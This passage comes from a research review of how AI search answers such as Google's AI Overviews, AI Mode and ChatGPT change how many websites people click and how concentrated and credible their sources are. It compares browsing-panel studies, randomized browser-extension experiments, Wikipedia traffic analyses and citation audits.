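- In exclusion probing, they started a new conversation each time and listed every name so far as off limits.

The default answer shows what most people will see. Follow-ups and requests for ten show what a curious person could get with little trouble. Exclusion probing, which is too laborious for ordinary users, estimates how much the model could produce at all. With ten responses each, the default gave 2.9 different valid names on average, exclusion probing 7.8 and follow-up questions 8.2. A gap like this suggests that the model can produce alternatives but leaves them out by default, which a designer could change.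 If probing also yields few names, the model may be unable to produce the alternatives, and a different prompt will not help.

Kirsten and colleagues summarize the gap by dividing default diversity by the diversity found through exclusion probing. The ratio can mislead when probing fails. For stories about a well-known poet, 100 ordinary requests to GPT-4o produced 21 valid names, while 100 rounds of probing produced one, for a ratio of 21. A ratio that high would normally suggest that the model's ordinary answers already covered everything it could produce. Researchers should therefore publish both counts alongside the ratio.

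### Comparing lists of sources

Breadth and overlap are separate questions. An AI answer and a results page can each draw on ten sites and have none in common. The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of ten sites with three in common have a Jaccard similarity of 3/17, or 0.18. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found the same average similarity between the sources of AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results.

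When one list is longer than the other, the same overlap can look large or small depending on the measure. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared the sources of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions with the top five ordinary results. The AI Overviews had 23,657 sources, the ordinary results had 14,443, and 6,412 were in both. The AI Overviews therefore cited 44% of the ordinary results, but 27% of their own sources were among those results, and the Jaccard similarity was 0.20. If the AI Overviews had cited every ordinary result, the Jaccard similarity would still have been 0.61. List length is less of a problem in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, where both lists averaged about nine sources.

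Jaccard similarity also leaves out order. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) recommends rank-biased overlap (RBO) where position matters, as it does on a results page:

RBO = (1 − r) · Σ r^(d − 1) · A_d

A_d is the fraction of the top d items that the lists share, and r, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls further down the lists. Two lists of ten sites have a Jaccard similarity of 0.05 whether they share only their top site or only their last. With r at 0.9 and the sum stopped at ten, their RBO score is 0.24 if they share the top site and 0.004 if they share the last.

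AI systems can also cite different sources when someone repeats the same question, so low overlap between two systems might be noise. Researchers can check this by running each system twice and comparing the sources it cites. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* did this and found that the differences between systems were much greater than the differences between runs.

All of these measures depend on what counts as one source. Li and colleagues counted an encyclopedia, a question-and-answer service and a publishing platform under baidu.com as three sites because users see them as separate services. That is reasonable for studying what appears on the screen but not for studying who controls it. If the three small sites in the wine example had one owner, richness would fall from 4 to 2 and the inverse HHI from 1.92 to 1.72. Counting Reddit or YouTube as a single source is the opposite error,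 because thousands of unconnected people post there.

Domain counts also miss copying, because five newspapers that run the same news agency report count as five sources. Researchers could detect this by splitting the cited pages into claims, as Wright and colleagues split answers, and checking whether each page adds new ones. Even then, the visible links may not match what the system used. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites work by Strauss and colleagues, who studied about 14,000 conversations with search-enabled models and found a large gap between the pages the models apparently visited and the pages they cited.

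### Choosing a comparison

Narrowing is a decrease in breadth, so measuring it requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Wright and colleagues found that newer models mostly gave more varied claims than older ones, but that every model gave less varied claims than web pages from Google search.

Search results are the easiest comparison to collect, and they show what a person could have read. Their breadth depends on how many the researcher includes. *Does the Citation Matter?* used the top five results, while Wright and colleagues used up to 40 pages per topic. They compared those pages with the answers to 200 differently worded requests, so their result describes what a population could find. It does not show that a person who reads one AI answer gets fewer claims than a person who opens one link.

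The pages that people open are closer to what they read. In the records that Shi and colleagues used, 61.7 million Google queries led to 31.5 million visits to other websites, or about one visit for every two queries. Comparing that rate with the number of sources in an AI Overview, such as nine, overstates the breadth of the AI answer, because a sentence based on a page gives a reader much less than the page does. It would be fairer to compare the claims in the answer with the claims on the pages that similar searchers open.

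The best way to measure the effect of AI answers would be to compare the same person asking the same question with and without them. Nobody can observe both versions of one search, so researchers approximate this by switching AI answers off for a randomly chosen group. Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't is much weaker, since the two groups may be looking for different things. However, random assignment can't detect losses that affect both groups equally. If a local newspaper closes because its readers switched to AI answers, people in both groups lose it, so the difference between the groups won't show the loss.

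## Do people visit fewer websites when an AI answer appears?

### Browsing records from March 2025

The best-known figures on this question come from the Pew Research Center. In March 2025, 900 US adults let Pew record the web pages they visited, including 91,121 visits to Google results pages. Pew published its findings that July in *Google users are less likely to click on links*. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the analysis in more detail.

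People clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They followed a link in the overview on about 1% of those visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with an overview (26%) than after a page without one (16%). However, Pew counted a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds, so a brief interruption could count as the end of a session.

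Pew used copies of the search pages collected on April 10 and 11 to work out which of the March searches had produced an overview, but Google may have added or dropped some overviews in the meantime. If the resulting errors were random, they made the gap between searches with and without an overview look smaller than it was. The 1% figure may also be an undercount, because Pew checked only the first three sources in each overview and not the ones behind the "Show all" button.

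A bigger problem is that Google chooses which searches get an overview. In Pew's data about 18% did, and these tended to be longer, to begin with a question word, or to contain both a noun and a verb. Someone who types "how long to boil an egg" wants one fact and might not have clicked on anything even before AI, while someone who types "bbc news" wants a website and will almost certainly click. These two kinds of search would have different click rates even if overviews had no effect.

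Chapekis and colleagues tried to account for this with a regression that controlled for each query's length and grammar and for how readily each panelist clicked in general. The gap remained, though it was smaller for longer queries. But the form of a query is only a hint of its purpose. "Egg calories" and "bbc news" are both two words long and neither is a question, but someone typing the first probably wants a fact, and someone typing the second probably wants a website. The researchers say their data cannot support causal claims.

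Google dismissed the study for its "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic*, which quotes the remark, points out that Google did not explain the flaws or give any figures of its own.

### An experiment that hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to remove the overviews for some people and not for others. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The 1,065 participants kept the extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. It recorded their searches and clicks, and it assigned each person at random to one of three arms:

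- The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual.
- For another 374, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- For the remaining 295, it sent every search to AI Mode.

Because the extension deleted overviews as they arrived, Agarwal and Sen knew which searches would have shown one. About 42% did, and the share was similar whether or not people could see the overviews. These are the averages for the first two groups, from 70,132 searches:

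| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

When an overview appeared, people made 38% fewer clicks on unpaid links. On the other searches, where the extension had nothing to delete, the small differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the overview itself caused the drop. Clicks on advertisements did not measurably change.

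The table also allows a check on Pew's method. Someone with only the control group's data, which is in effect the kind Pew had, would have compared 0.38 with 0.63 and concluded that overviews went with 40% fewer clicks. The experiment puts the true effect at 38%. In this sample, at least, the difference between the two kinds of query explained very little of the gap, so the problem that most worried Pew's critics probably did not distort its figures much.

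PPC Land reports that Agarwal and Sen posted their paper on April 3 and revised it on June 17. The revised estimates are slightly larger, at 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches, in which the user opens no link. Some reports have presented the decrease in clicks as an equal increase from hiding overviews, including Karooya, which wrote that hiding them "increased organic clicks by 39.8%". The percentages differ because the increase is measured from a smaller starting number. For example, a fall from 0.61 to 0.38 is a 38% decrease, but a return to 0.61 is a 61% increase. On the revised estimate, hiding overviews raised clicks by about 66%.

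The headline percentage also applies only to searches that trigger an overview. Across all searches, people made 0.52 clicks per search with overviews and 0.64 without, a drop of 19%. On searches that triggered an overview, the average person made about 16 clicks in two weeks and would have made nearly 24 without overviews. The overall loss will grow if Google shows overviews more often, even if the effect of each one stays the same.

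Among searches that led to at least one click, people clicked an average of about 1.36 times with overviews and 1.33 times without. These averages come from dividing clicks per search by the share of searches with any click. If overviews mainly discouraged people from opening a second or third page to compare, the average would be lower with overviews. Overviews seem instead to have turned some searches into ones with no click and left the rest much as they were. This is only suggestive, because the searches that led to clicks with overviews may differ from those that led to clicks without them.

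Agarwal and Sen also found that the first result received 0.12 clicks per search when an overview appeared at the top of the page, compared with 0.23 without one. The second received 0.04 instead of 0.09, and the third 0.02 instead of 0.05. The first result lost the most clicks, but the second and third lost at least as large a share of theirs, so the decline doesn't appear to have been limited to the most obvious site.

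Overviews lower down the page had no effect, with 0.68 clicks per search when people could see them and 0.69 when they could not. But Google did not place them at random, and it may put them lower on searches where people want to visit a site anyway, so this result does not show that moving the summaries down would protect websites.

The participants were not typical of Google users. They were paid, used desktop computers, and had to have visited at least 25 websites in the previous 20 days. The experiment did not cover phones, where an overview can fill the whole screen. The effect was larger for people over 37 and for those more comfortable with AI tools, so the average effect could change as more people get used to reading summaries.

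### A second experiment, and AI Mode

Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa ran a similar experiment with 1,100 people in *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience* (August 2026). They removed AI Overviews and AI Mode for some participants and limited others to AI Mode. The changes lasted a week, according to Dobler's *Studie* (2026). Removing the AI features raised the click-through rate, here the share of searches that led to an outside website, by 8.8 percentage points, while limiting people to AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points (summarized in Lazuk, *Examining New Research*, 2026).

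The first of these agrees well with Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which 40% of all searches led to a click with overviews and 50% without, a difference of 10 points. The two teams worked separately and with different participants, so the result is much less likely to be an accident of one sample or one piece of software.

The two teams' results differ more for AI Mode. Agarwal and Sen found that 30% of AI Mode searches led to a click, 10 percentage points lower than in the control group, while Wang and colleagues found a drop almost twice as large. This may be because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation, including any follow-up questions, as one search, so a single search had more chances to lead to a click.

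Another is that many of Agarwal and Sen's participants would not tolerate AI Mode. Far more people uninstalled the extension in this group than in the other two, and others installed a second extension that sent them back to plain web results. The people who remained presumably minded AI Mode least, and they may also differ from the rest in how often they click. Agarwal and Sen had expected this and treat the AI Mode results as exploratory. Even those who stayed rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding things at about 3 out of 5, compared with about 4 in the other groups.

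Wang and colleagues also found that AI Mode lowered people's satisfaction, their trust in what they found and their sense of agency, meaning how much they felt in control of searching, judging sources and getting to the information they wanted. People complained of seeing fewer or less varied sources and of having trouble reaching particular websites. They clicked less on news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia, and had fewer but longer search sessions.

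These complaints are the closest either experiment comes to showing that users noticed a narrowing. They are weaker evidence than the click counts, because people who have just lost a familiar tool are likely to find fault with its replacement. Both teams also sent people to AI Mode for every search, including ones like "bbc news", where a conversation is a nuisance. People who choose AI Mode will mostly use it for questions that suit it, and may lose less by using it.

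The click counts may also overstate the drop in people's reading. Wang and colleagues found that AI Mode raised the use of rival search engines such as Bing and DuckDuckGo by 11.2 percentage points, so people may have reached some websites through those engines instead of Google.

### Visits to Wikipedia

Experiments with an extension last a few weeks and involve about a thousand people. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan instead used public traffic data for hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles, many of which exist in several languages. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, before bringing them to most other countries. If visits to the English article on volcanoes fell while visits to the German one did not, overviews might be the reason.

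This method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts the change in a second group from the change in the first. The second group's change is used to estimate how the first would have changed anyway, which works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and estimated that overviews had reduced daily traffic to the English ones by about 15%. In the newest version, they estimate a reduction of 5.45% using German articles for comparison and 4.82% using French ones. The two versions differ in at least three ways.

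1. What they counted. The first version used all page views, but roughly 40% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from people following links from one article to another. The newest version counts only visits that arrive directly from a search engine, which is closer to what Google's overviews could affect.
2. The comparison. German and French replaced the four earlier languages.
3. The arithmetic. The first version compared changes in the number of views, while the newest compares percentage changes.

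The estimated effect depends heavily on whether the losses are compared in views or in percentages. In the first version, English articles fell from an average of about 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242. Articles in the other languages fell from about 153 to 133, a loss of 21 after rounding. Subtracting one loss from the other leaves 221 views, or 15% of the original English traffic. But the English articles lost 17% of their views and the others lost 14%. Compared as percentages, English did only about 3.5% worse. The two methods differ this much because the other editions had so few readers that even a steep fall in their traffic subtracts few views from the English loss.

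The newest version avoids this with the following model:

E[visits] = exp(α + δ + β · English · Post)

α stands for the usual popularity of an article in a given language, and δ for whatever affected both languages in a given month. English is 1 for the English edition and 0 for the other, and Post is 1 from May 2024 onward and 0 before. The effect of overviews is exp(β) − 1. With German as the comparison, β was −0.0561, an effect of −5.45%.

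The estimate still depends on which language edition is used for comparison. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used Japanese with the new model, over a shorter period, they estimated a loss of 16.53%. They put more weight on German and French, whose readers are more like those of the English edition. The margin for error is not wide, since the result holds only if any unrelated shift in traffic is no more than 40% as large as the biggest one before the launch for German, or 35% for French. The two experiments are better evidence that overviews reduce clicks, and the Wikipedia data mainly show that the loss was visible on a real website with a very large readership. The newest estimate of that loss is about 100 million visits a month.

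A 5% loss is compatible with a 38% drop in clicks because the 38% applies to searches where an overview appeared. The Wikipedia figure averages over every search visit to the English edition, including visits from countries that did not yet have overviews and from searches that did not trigger one. If half of the visits came from the United States and a fifth of those searches showed an overview, a 38% loss on the affected searches would reduce the total by about 4%. The Wikipedia data are also from 2024, when overviews were new.

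Google disputes the use of referrals as the measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). The objection has some merit if the question is whether readers are better off, since a visit is only a means to an end, but much less if the question is how many websites people open.

### Google's replies

Reid's main claim, that total clicks from Google to websites were stable from one year to the next, does not contradict any of these results. If people made 20% more searches but clicked 19% less often on each, the total would barely change. The total could also be flat if clicks would have risen without the overviews.

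Search Engine Roundtable noted that when Reid made the claim in August 2025, overviews had already been running in the United States for more than a year. Her baseline year therefore began after the launch, so any drop in the first weeks would have lowered both sides of the comparison. The site also noted that she gave no data.

Google could still be right that AI features lead people to search more. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, but their estimate was imprecise. People who saw overviews made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, and people who did not made about five fewer, with a margin of error running from about 22 fewer to about 12 more. Even counting clicks from any extra searches, people who saw overviews made fewer clicks in total.

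Reid also argued that overviews mostly eliminate poor visits, which end almost at once. If so, fewer of the remaining visits should end immediately, and the average time spent on the page should rise. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reports that Agarwal and Sen checked this in the revised version of their paper and found no measurable difference in bounce rates, time on the site or returns to the search page. The missing visits seem to have been about as good as the ones that remained. A sample of this size could miss a small difference, but the difference would be large if Google's explanation were correct.

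Google could resolve most of these doubts by switching off overviews for a random sample of its users. It could do this far more easily than outsiders can with a browser extension, and it could include phones as well as desktops and run the test for much longer than two weeks.

In September 2025 a US judge, Amit Mehta, refused to make Google let publishers withhold their pages from its AI features, partly because he had heard no testimony from any publisher. "There can be no cure without evidence to support it," he wrote. Radsch argues that the experiment now supplies that evidence and that, although it came too late for Mehta's case, competition authorities in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and India can still use it. Agarwal and Sen are more careful, saying that their results show how AI answers replace visits but do not establish that Google broke competition law.

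### Searches that end without a click

People often find what they need on a results page without clicking anything, and they did so long before AI Overviews. Researchers call this good abandonment. The page might show a football score, the weather, or enough text from a website to answer the question. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, about half of all searches ended without a click even when the extension hid every overview. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate, based on the research firm SparkToro's analysis of traffic data, that up to 68% of US Google searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026. Some of those searches would have ended that way without AI answers.

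A search without a click can also be a failure, because the user may have given up or be about to try different words. Click data don't distinguish these cases from good abandonment, so Agarwal and Sen asked the participants about their experience. After two weeks, people with and without overviews gave almost identical ratings for satisfaction, information quality and how easily they found the information. The extra searches without clicks were therefore mostly not failures, since failures would have lowered the ratings. But people without overviews, who had to click more, didn't feel that they were working harder either.

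The survey can't show that overviews "give users nothing", as Radsch's headline claims. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to Google or were unsure whether there had been one, and people are unlikely to report missing something they don't know is gone. The survey also didn't measure whether they got correct answers. Overviews could save ten seconds on a search, or be wrong one time in twenty, without affecting people's ratings out of five.

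Satisfaction is a particularly poor measure of narrowing, because people don't miss an explanation they never knew existed. Suppose someone asks how often to repot an orchid, reads "every one to two years", and is satisfied. A page by an experienced grower might have explained that it depends on the potting material and that some orchids do badly when moved at all. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg loses nothing by skipping the other pages, but both people would give the same rating of four out of five.

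### From clicks to distinct websites

The most direct measure here is the number of different websites each person visits, with and without AI answers. Clicks can fall without changing that number. If someone opened Wikipedia ten times in a week and AI overviews removed seven of those visits, their clicks to Wikipedia would fall by 70%, but they would still have visited the same number of websites.

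Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen report how many different websites each person visits, and the Wikipedia study could not, because it covers only one website. Lazuk's summary of Wang and colleagues gives clicks to several kinds of site but no count of different sites per person. The browsing data from both Pew's study and Agarwal and Sen's would allow such a count. Agarwal and Sen did count the different websites each participant visited in the 20 days before the experiment, but only to check that the groups were alike at the start. In their preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), they promised evidence on how traffic is distributed across publishers, so a later version may fill the gap. In *Beyond Search* (2026), Gholami, Firullo and colleagues also say that systematic evidence on how language models change individual browsing is limited.

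Agarwal and Sen's figures give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Hiding overviews gave each person about eight more clicks in two weeks. If each click had gone to a website the person would not otherwise have opened, that would add about eight websites. Before the experiment, the same people had visited about 200 different websites in 20 days. Unless the extra clicks would have led to many others, overviews only slightly reduced the overall variety of people's browsing.

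However, that total covers all browsing, including banking and shopping, which people rarely do to learn about the world. For searches that triggered an overview, the loss was eight clicks out of nearly 24, or about a third. If people use those searches mainly to find things out, the effect on their sources of information could be much larger than the effect on their overall browsing. How much larger depends on whether the lost visits would have been to new websites or to the few they usually visit.

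Click counts also exclude the websites a summary draws on. In 100 searches with an overview, Agarwal and Sen's participants opened 23 fewer pages than they would have without one, but they also saw 100 summaries, many of which would have combined material from several sites. Only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment came from citations in overviews.

AI summaries vary in how much they keep from their sources. A summary about boiling eggs can include everything useful from five recipe sites, but one about repotting orchids might merge advice from a grower, a garden center and a potting mix manufacturer into one sentence. The reader would not learn which of them recommended buying new potting mix every year. A reader who opened the page would have seen who wrote it and what they were selling. Someone who reads only the summary also has to rely on the system's choice of websites.

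## Which websites AI answers cite and send visitors to

An AI answer can cite a website without sending it any visitors, so the sites that appear in answers are not always the ones that gain readers. Researchers study citations by running thousands of searches and recording the links, but they need browsing records or estimates of web traffic to study visits.

### The sites that AI Overviews cite

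Aral and colleagues ran the widest study of citations. They entered about 12,000 English-language queries on Google in 2024 and again in 2025, from up to 243 countries, and collected 2.8 million results. They then looked up each cited site on Cisco's list of the million busiest domains. AI Overviews linked to the top thousand sites more often than ordinary results did, and to less popular sites less often.

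Figures in the supplement seem to conflict with the second half of that finding. About 23.3% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from Cisco's list, against 21.2% of those in ordinary results. The researchers treated missing domains as the least visited, so by this measure AI Overviews were slightly more likely to cite an obscure site. The two results could both be true if the supplement counts each domain once while the main comparison averages over searches. Aral and colleagues do not discuss the difference, so the shift towards the top thousand is the safer finding.

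They also measured what they call response variety, the average distance between embeddings of each pair of sentences or bullet points in an AI Overview, and did the same for the text snippets on the results page. AI Overviews had less variety in every subject area, even after a model had paraphrased both kinds of text to make their style more similar. Some of this gap is probably because the sentences in an Overview have to form one coherent explanation, while the ten snippets were written independently by different people.

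Some AI answers cite no sources. AI Overviews showed references 92% of the time on most subjects but 50% on Covid, though the sample included only 74 Covid queries.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used searches that were popular at the time. For 40 days in March and April 2026, they collected the queries that Google listed as trending in the United States and ran each one in a fresh browser, making 55,393 searches. Slightly more than half were about sport. An AI Overview appeared on 13.7% of the pages and typically cited eight sources. The researchers compared those citations with all the links on the first page of results for the same searches:

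| Share going to | AI Overview citations | First-page links |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 most frequent sites | 20.0% | 47.0% |
| The 10 most frequent sites | 29.7% | 54.5% |
| The 50 most frequent sites | 48.3% | 67.6% |
| The 100 most frequent sites | 57.1% | 72.3% |

Here the AI Overviews were the less concentrated of the two. This is consistent with the finding about the top thousand sites, because a system that spread its citations evenly over the thousand busiest websites would have very low concentration but never cite anything obscure.

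The comparison also depends on what was on the results page. The totals work out to about 32 first-page links per search, far more than the traditional ten. Half of those links led to social media, video and discussion platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, which received only 14% of the citations in AI Overviews. Having so many links to Facebook and YouTube makes the results page look more concentrated by comparison.

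Nearly 30% of the domains that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results, and only 31.5% were among the first five links. The cited sites from beyond the first page scored slightly higher for credibility than the cited sites on it, and only 3% of the citations from beyond the first page went to social platforms. This gives some support to the argument that AI answers show people sites they would not otherwise have come across, although few people follow the links in an AI Overview.

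Google's selection is also not the only one possible. In June and July 2026, Li and colleagues put 500 queries to Google and to Baidu, China's best-known search engine, in English and in Chinese translation. Baidu hardly ever gave an AI answer to the English versions, which leaves three sets to compare:

| | Baidu, Chinese | Google, Chinese | Google, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites cited per answer | 15.0 | 18.6 | 16.7 |
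| Different sites in all answers | 443 | 2,843 | 2,677 |
| Share of the most-cited site | 27.1% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.895 | 0.500 | 0.462 |

A Baidu answer cited nearly as many sites as a Google answer, but Baidu's answers repeatedly cited the same sites. The most frequently cited included several of Baidu's own services. A reader who saw only one answer with 15 sources could not detect this repetition.

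Li and colleagues' audit shows that the range of cited sites depends heavily on the company that runs the system and also varies with the language of the question. Google's Chinese and English answers had only 179 sites in common out of 5,341, though overlap is bound to be low when so many sites appear only once or twice. The audit cannot show that AI narrowed Baidu's range of sources, because Li and colleagues did not collect ordinary search results, and Baidu's list of links may favour its own services just as much. They also searched from Milan, and people in China may see something different.

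### Why the findings on credibility differ

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search results did. Xu and colleagues, however, found that the sources cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average, scoring 0.732 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for the links on the first page of results.

The studies' different rating systems can't fully explain why their results differ. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates media outlets for accuracy and political lean. Xu and colleagues mainly used a score that combines several sets of expert and public ratings, but AI Overviews still scored higher when they repeated the comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's accuracy ratings. AI Overviews had a tiny advantage on a third set of ratings, and there was no significant difference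 on a fourth, which is based on the links between news sites.

The way the researchers grouped the ratings could still affect the comparison. Media Bias/Fact Check rates outlets as high, medium or low credibility, and Aral and colleagues merged medium and low into one group called "low". Suppose a results page has five high-credibility links and five low-credibility links to conspiracy sites, while an AI Overview has four high-credibility links and six medium ones. If high counts as 1, medium as 0.5 and low as 0, the AI Overview scores better, averaging 0.7 against the results page's 0.5. After the merger it scores worse, because 60% of its links count as low, against 50% of the results page's.

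The choice of comparison probably matters more. Xu and colleagues also compared AI Overviews with only the links near the top of the page, where people are most likely to click:

| Ordinary links included | AI Overview score | Ordinary links' score |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

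(The AI Overview score varies a little because each row covers only searches with rated links on both sides.)

Most of the AI Overviews' advantage comes from links far down the page, and the result reverses when they are compared with only the first link or the first three. Aral and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the listed results that carry a snippet of text. A page usually has about ten of these, so their comparison is closest to the "first ten" row, where the difference is small enough that other queries could reverse it.

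The queries were very different. Aral and colleagues mostly used stored questions on general subjects, while Xu and colleagues used the day's news and sport in one country. Google may also have improved its selection between 2025 and 2026. Neither study can separate these explanations.

Ratings also exist for only some websites. Aral and colleagues could rate about a fifth of the domains, and Xu and colleagues about half of the first-page links and 60% of the citations. The rest could be universities, shops or the official site of a football league, and nobody knows whether including them would change the result. Together, the two studies support at most the conclusion that AI Overviews cite sources about as credible as the links near the top of the page, and the evidence of a large change in either direction is weak.

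### Visits to news sites

*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) tracked visits to 8,082 news and media sites from January 2022 to December 2025. It used monthly estimates from the traffic-data company Semrush of how many visits each site received from ordinary search and from five AI platforms. The sites include academic journals and foundation websites as well as newspapers and broadcasters.

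| Where visits began, 2025 | HHI | Effective number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 57 | 175 |
| Grok | 166 | 60 |
| Perplexity | 475 | 21 |

Visits from Perplexity, an AI search engine, were as concentrated as if 21 sites had shared them equally. The concentration of visits from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude was between that of Perplexity and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Whether visits came from ordinary search or from AI, the largest fifth of the sites received about 95% of them, so the extra concentration in AI visits was mainly among sites that were already large.

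AI platforms also sent people to different kinds of sites than ordinary search did. Newspapers received 23.6% of the visits from ordinary search but only 6–13% of those from AI platforms. Academic journals received 10–16% of the visits from AI platforms, compared with 1.7% from ordinary search, and foundations and other organizations received 22–34%, compared with 10.9%.

The average visit from an AI platform also led to a more accurate site than the average visit from ordinary search. Zhou and colleagues took accuracy scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, which run from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), and weighted them by visits. Ordinary search scored 2.50, and the AI platforms scored between 1.68 and 2.18. Perplexity had the best score but the highest concentration, while Grok had the worst score of the five platforms but the lowest concentration.

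Political lean barely changed on average. On a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), ordinary search scored −0.43 and four of the AI platforms were within 0.05 of that. Claude, at −0.72, was a little further left. But visits from AI platforms were more concentrated near the political center, where outlets received 53–66% of them, compared with 31% of visits from ordinary search. This may be good news for someone worried about misinformation, but it also means that outlets that argue for a side received a much smaller share of visits.

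These figures depend on both which links the platform shows and which ones users open. Visits could be concentrated because Perplexity cites few sites, or because its users click on sites they recognize.

### When publishers block AI crawlers

A publisher can use a text file called robots.txt to ask AI companies to keep their crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, off its site. The main AI companies have promised to respect these requests. Zhou and colleagues recovered old copies of these files from web archives and counted the sites that blocked crawlers used for answering questions, leaving out crawlers that only gather training data. By December 2025, 2,613 sites had at some point blocked ChatGPT, 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, 484 Claude, and 271 Grok.

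The publishers that block AI are mostly ones that careful readers would want as sources. Newspapers made up about a quarter of the sites sampled but between 47% and 96% of those that blocked, depending on the platform. Sites with high accuracy ratings made up just over half of the sample but at least 85% of the blockers, and hardly any unreliable sites blocked any platform.

Zhou and colleagues examined the sites that had not yet blocked each AI platform, weighting them by the visits they received from ordinary search in 2022. Because the weights were fixed, the results could change only when sites blocked a platform. As more publishers did so, the pool of sites open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became more concentrated, less accurate and somewhat more right-leaning. Gemini's pool became more concentrated but otherwise changed little.

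After a site blocked Perplexity, its visits from Perplexity fell by 46–48% relative to sites that had not blocked it. Zhou and colleagues then examined which sites gained the lost visits. When blocking rose by 10 percentage points among sites of similar size, Perplexity's visits to a given site in that group rose by about 52%. The same increase in blocking raised visits by 17% among sites with similar accuracy ratings and by only 4% among sites with a similar political lean. The largest publishers gained the most, and the smallest gained nothing. On this account, if *The New York Times* blocked Perplexity, its lost visitors would go to another national paper rather than a local one.

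The 52% estimate is large enough to raise some doubt. Zhou and colleagues divided the sites into five size groups, so it depends on how those groups fared over time. If Perplexity began to favour large publishers for some other reason while blocking was spreading among them, the data would look much the same. They also shuffled the sizes and ratings among the sites at random, and the effects then averaged about zero. This check guards against some errors, but shuffling would also have hidden a separate trend in favour of large publishers.

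Blocking doesn't seem to be the main cause of concentration. The HHI of visits from Perplexity rose from about 260 to about 590 over the period, reducing the effective number of sites from 38 to 17, while the concentration of the sites still open to Perplexity rose only slightly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the concentration came from how Perplexity selects sources or from what its users want.

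Publishers have had less freedom to opt out of AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues explain that, at the time of their study, a site could keep its text out of these summaries only by using settings that also affected how it appeared in ordinary search.

### Visits from ChatGPT to the whole web

Shi and colleagues looked beyond news, using the desktop browsing records of American households from October 2024 to July 2025 to find every outside website people reached from ChatGPT or Google. People opened at least one such site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. About three-quarters of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months, compared with about a tenth of households that used Google.

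A ChatGPT session differs from a query because it can contain a dozen questions, which should give more chances to click, or only a request to rewrite a cover letter, which gives none. The gap was still 29 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between households and weeks.

The gap between ChatGPT and Google is smaller when measured by total visits. The records contain 409,133 ChatGPT sessions and 168,111 visits from ChatGPT to other sites, or 0.41 visits per session, compared with 0.51 per Google query. If nearly all of those visits came from the recorded sessions, the ChatGPT sessions with any clicks must have averaged seven or eight visits each, compared with fewer than two for Google queries that led to a click. Most people seem to ignore ChatGPT's links, while a few use them heavily.

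Compared with Google's links, ChatGPT's links sent a larger share of visitors to reference sites (by 13.1 percentage points), online software tools (8.8 points) and academic research (5.4 points). They sent a smaller share to social media (by 15.7 points) and to sites that rely on advertising (27.5 points).

When Shi and colleagues pooled all the households, visits from Google were about three and a half times as concentrated as visits from ChatGPT. Their figures convert to an effective number of roughly 50 sites for Google and 180 for ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues found almost the opposite, with an effective number of 175 sites for ordinary search and between 21 and 60 for the AI platforms.

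The likeliest reason is that the two studies cover different parts of the web. Imagine that a search engine sends 60 of every 100 visitors to one social network and one each to 40 newspapers. A chatbot sends one visitor each to 80 reference sites and ten each to two newspapers. The effective numbers would be:

| | All sites | Newspapers only |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 2.7 | 40 |
| Chatbot | 36 | 2 |

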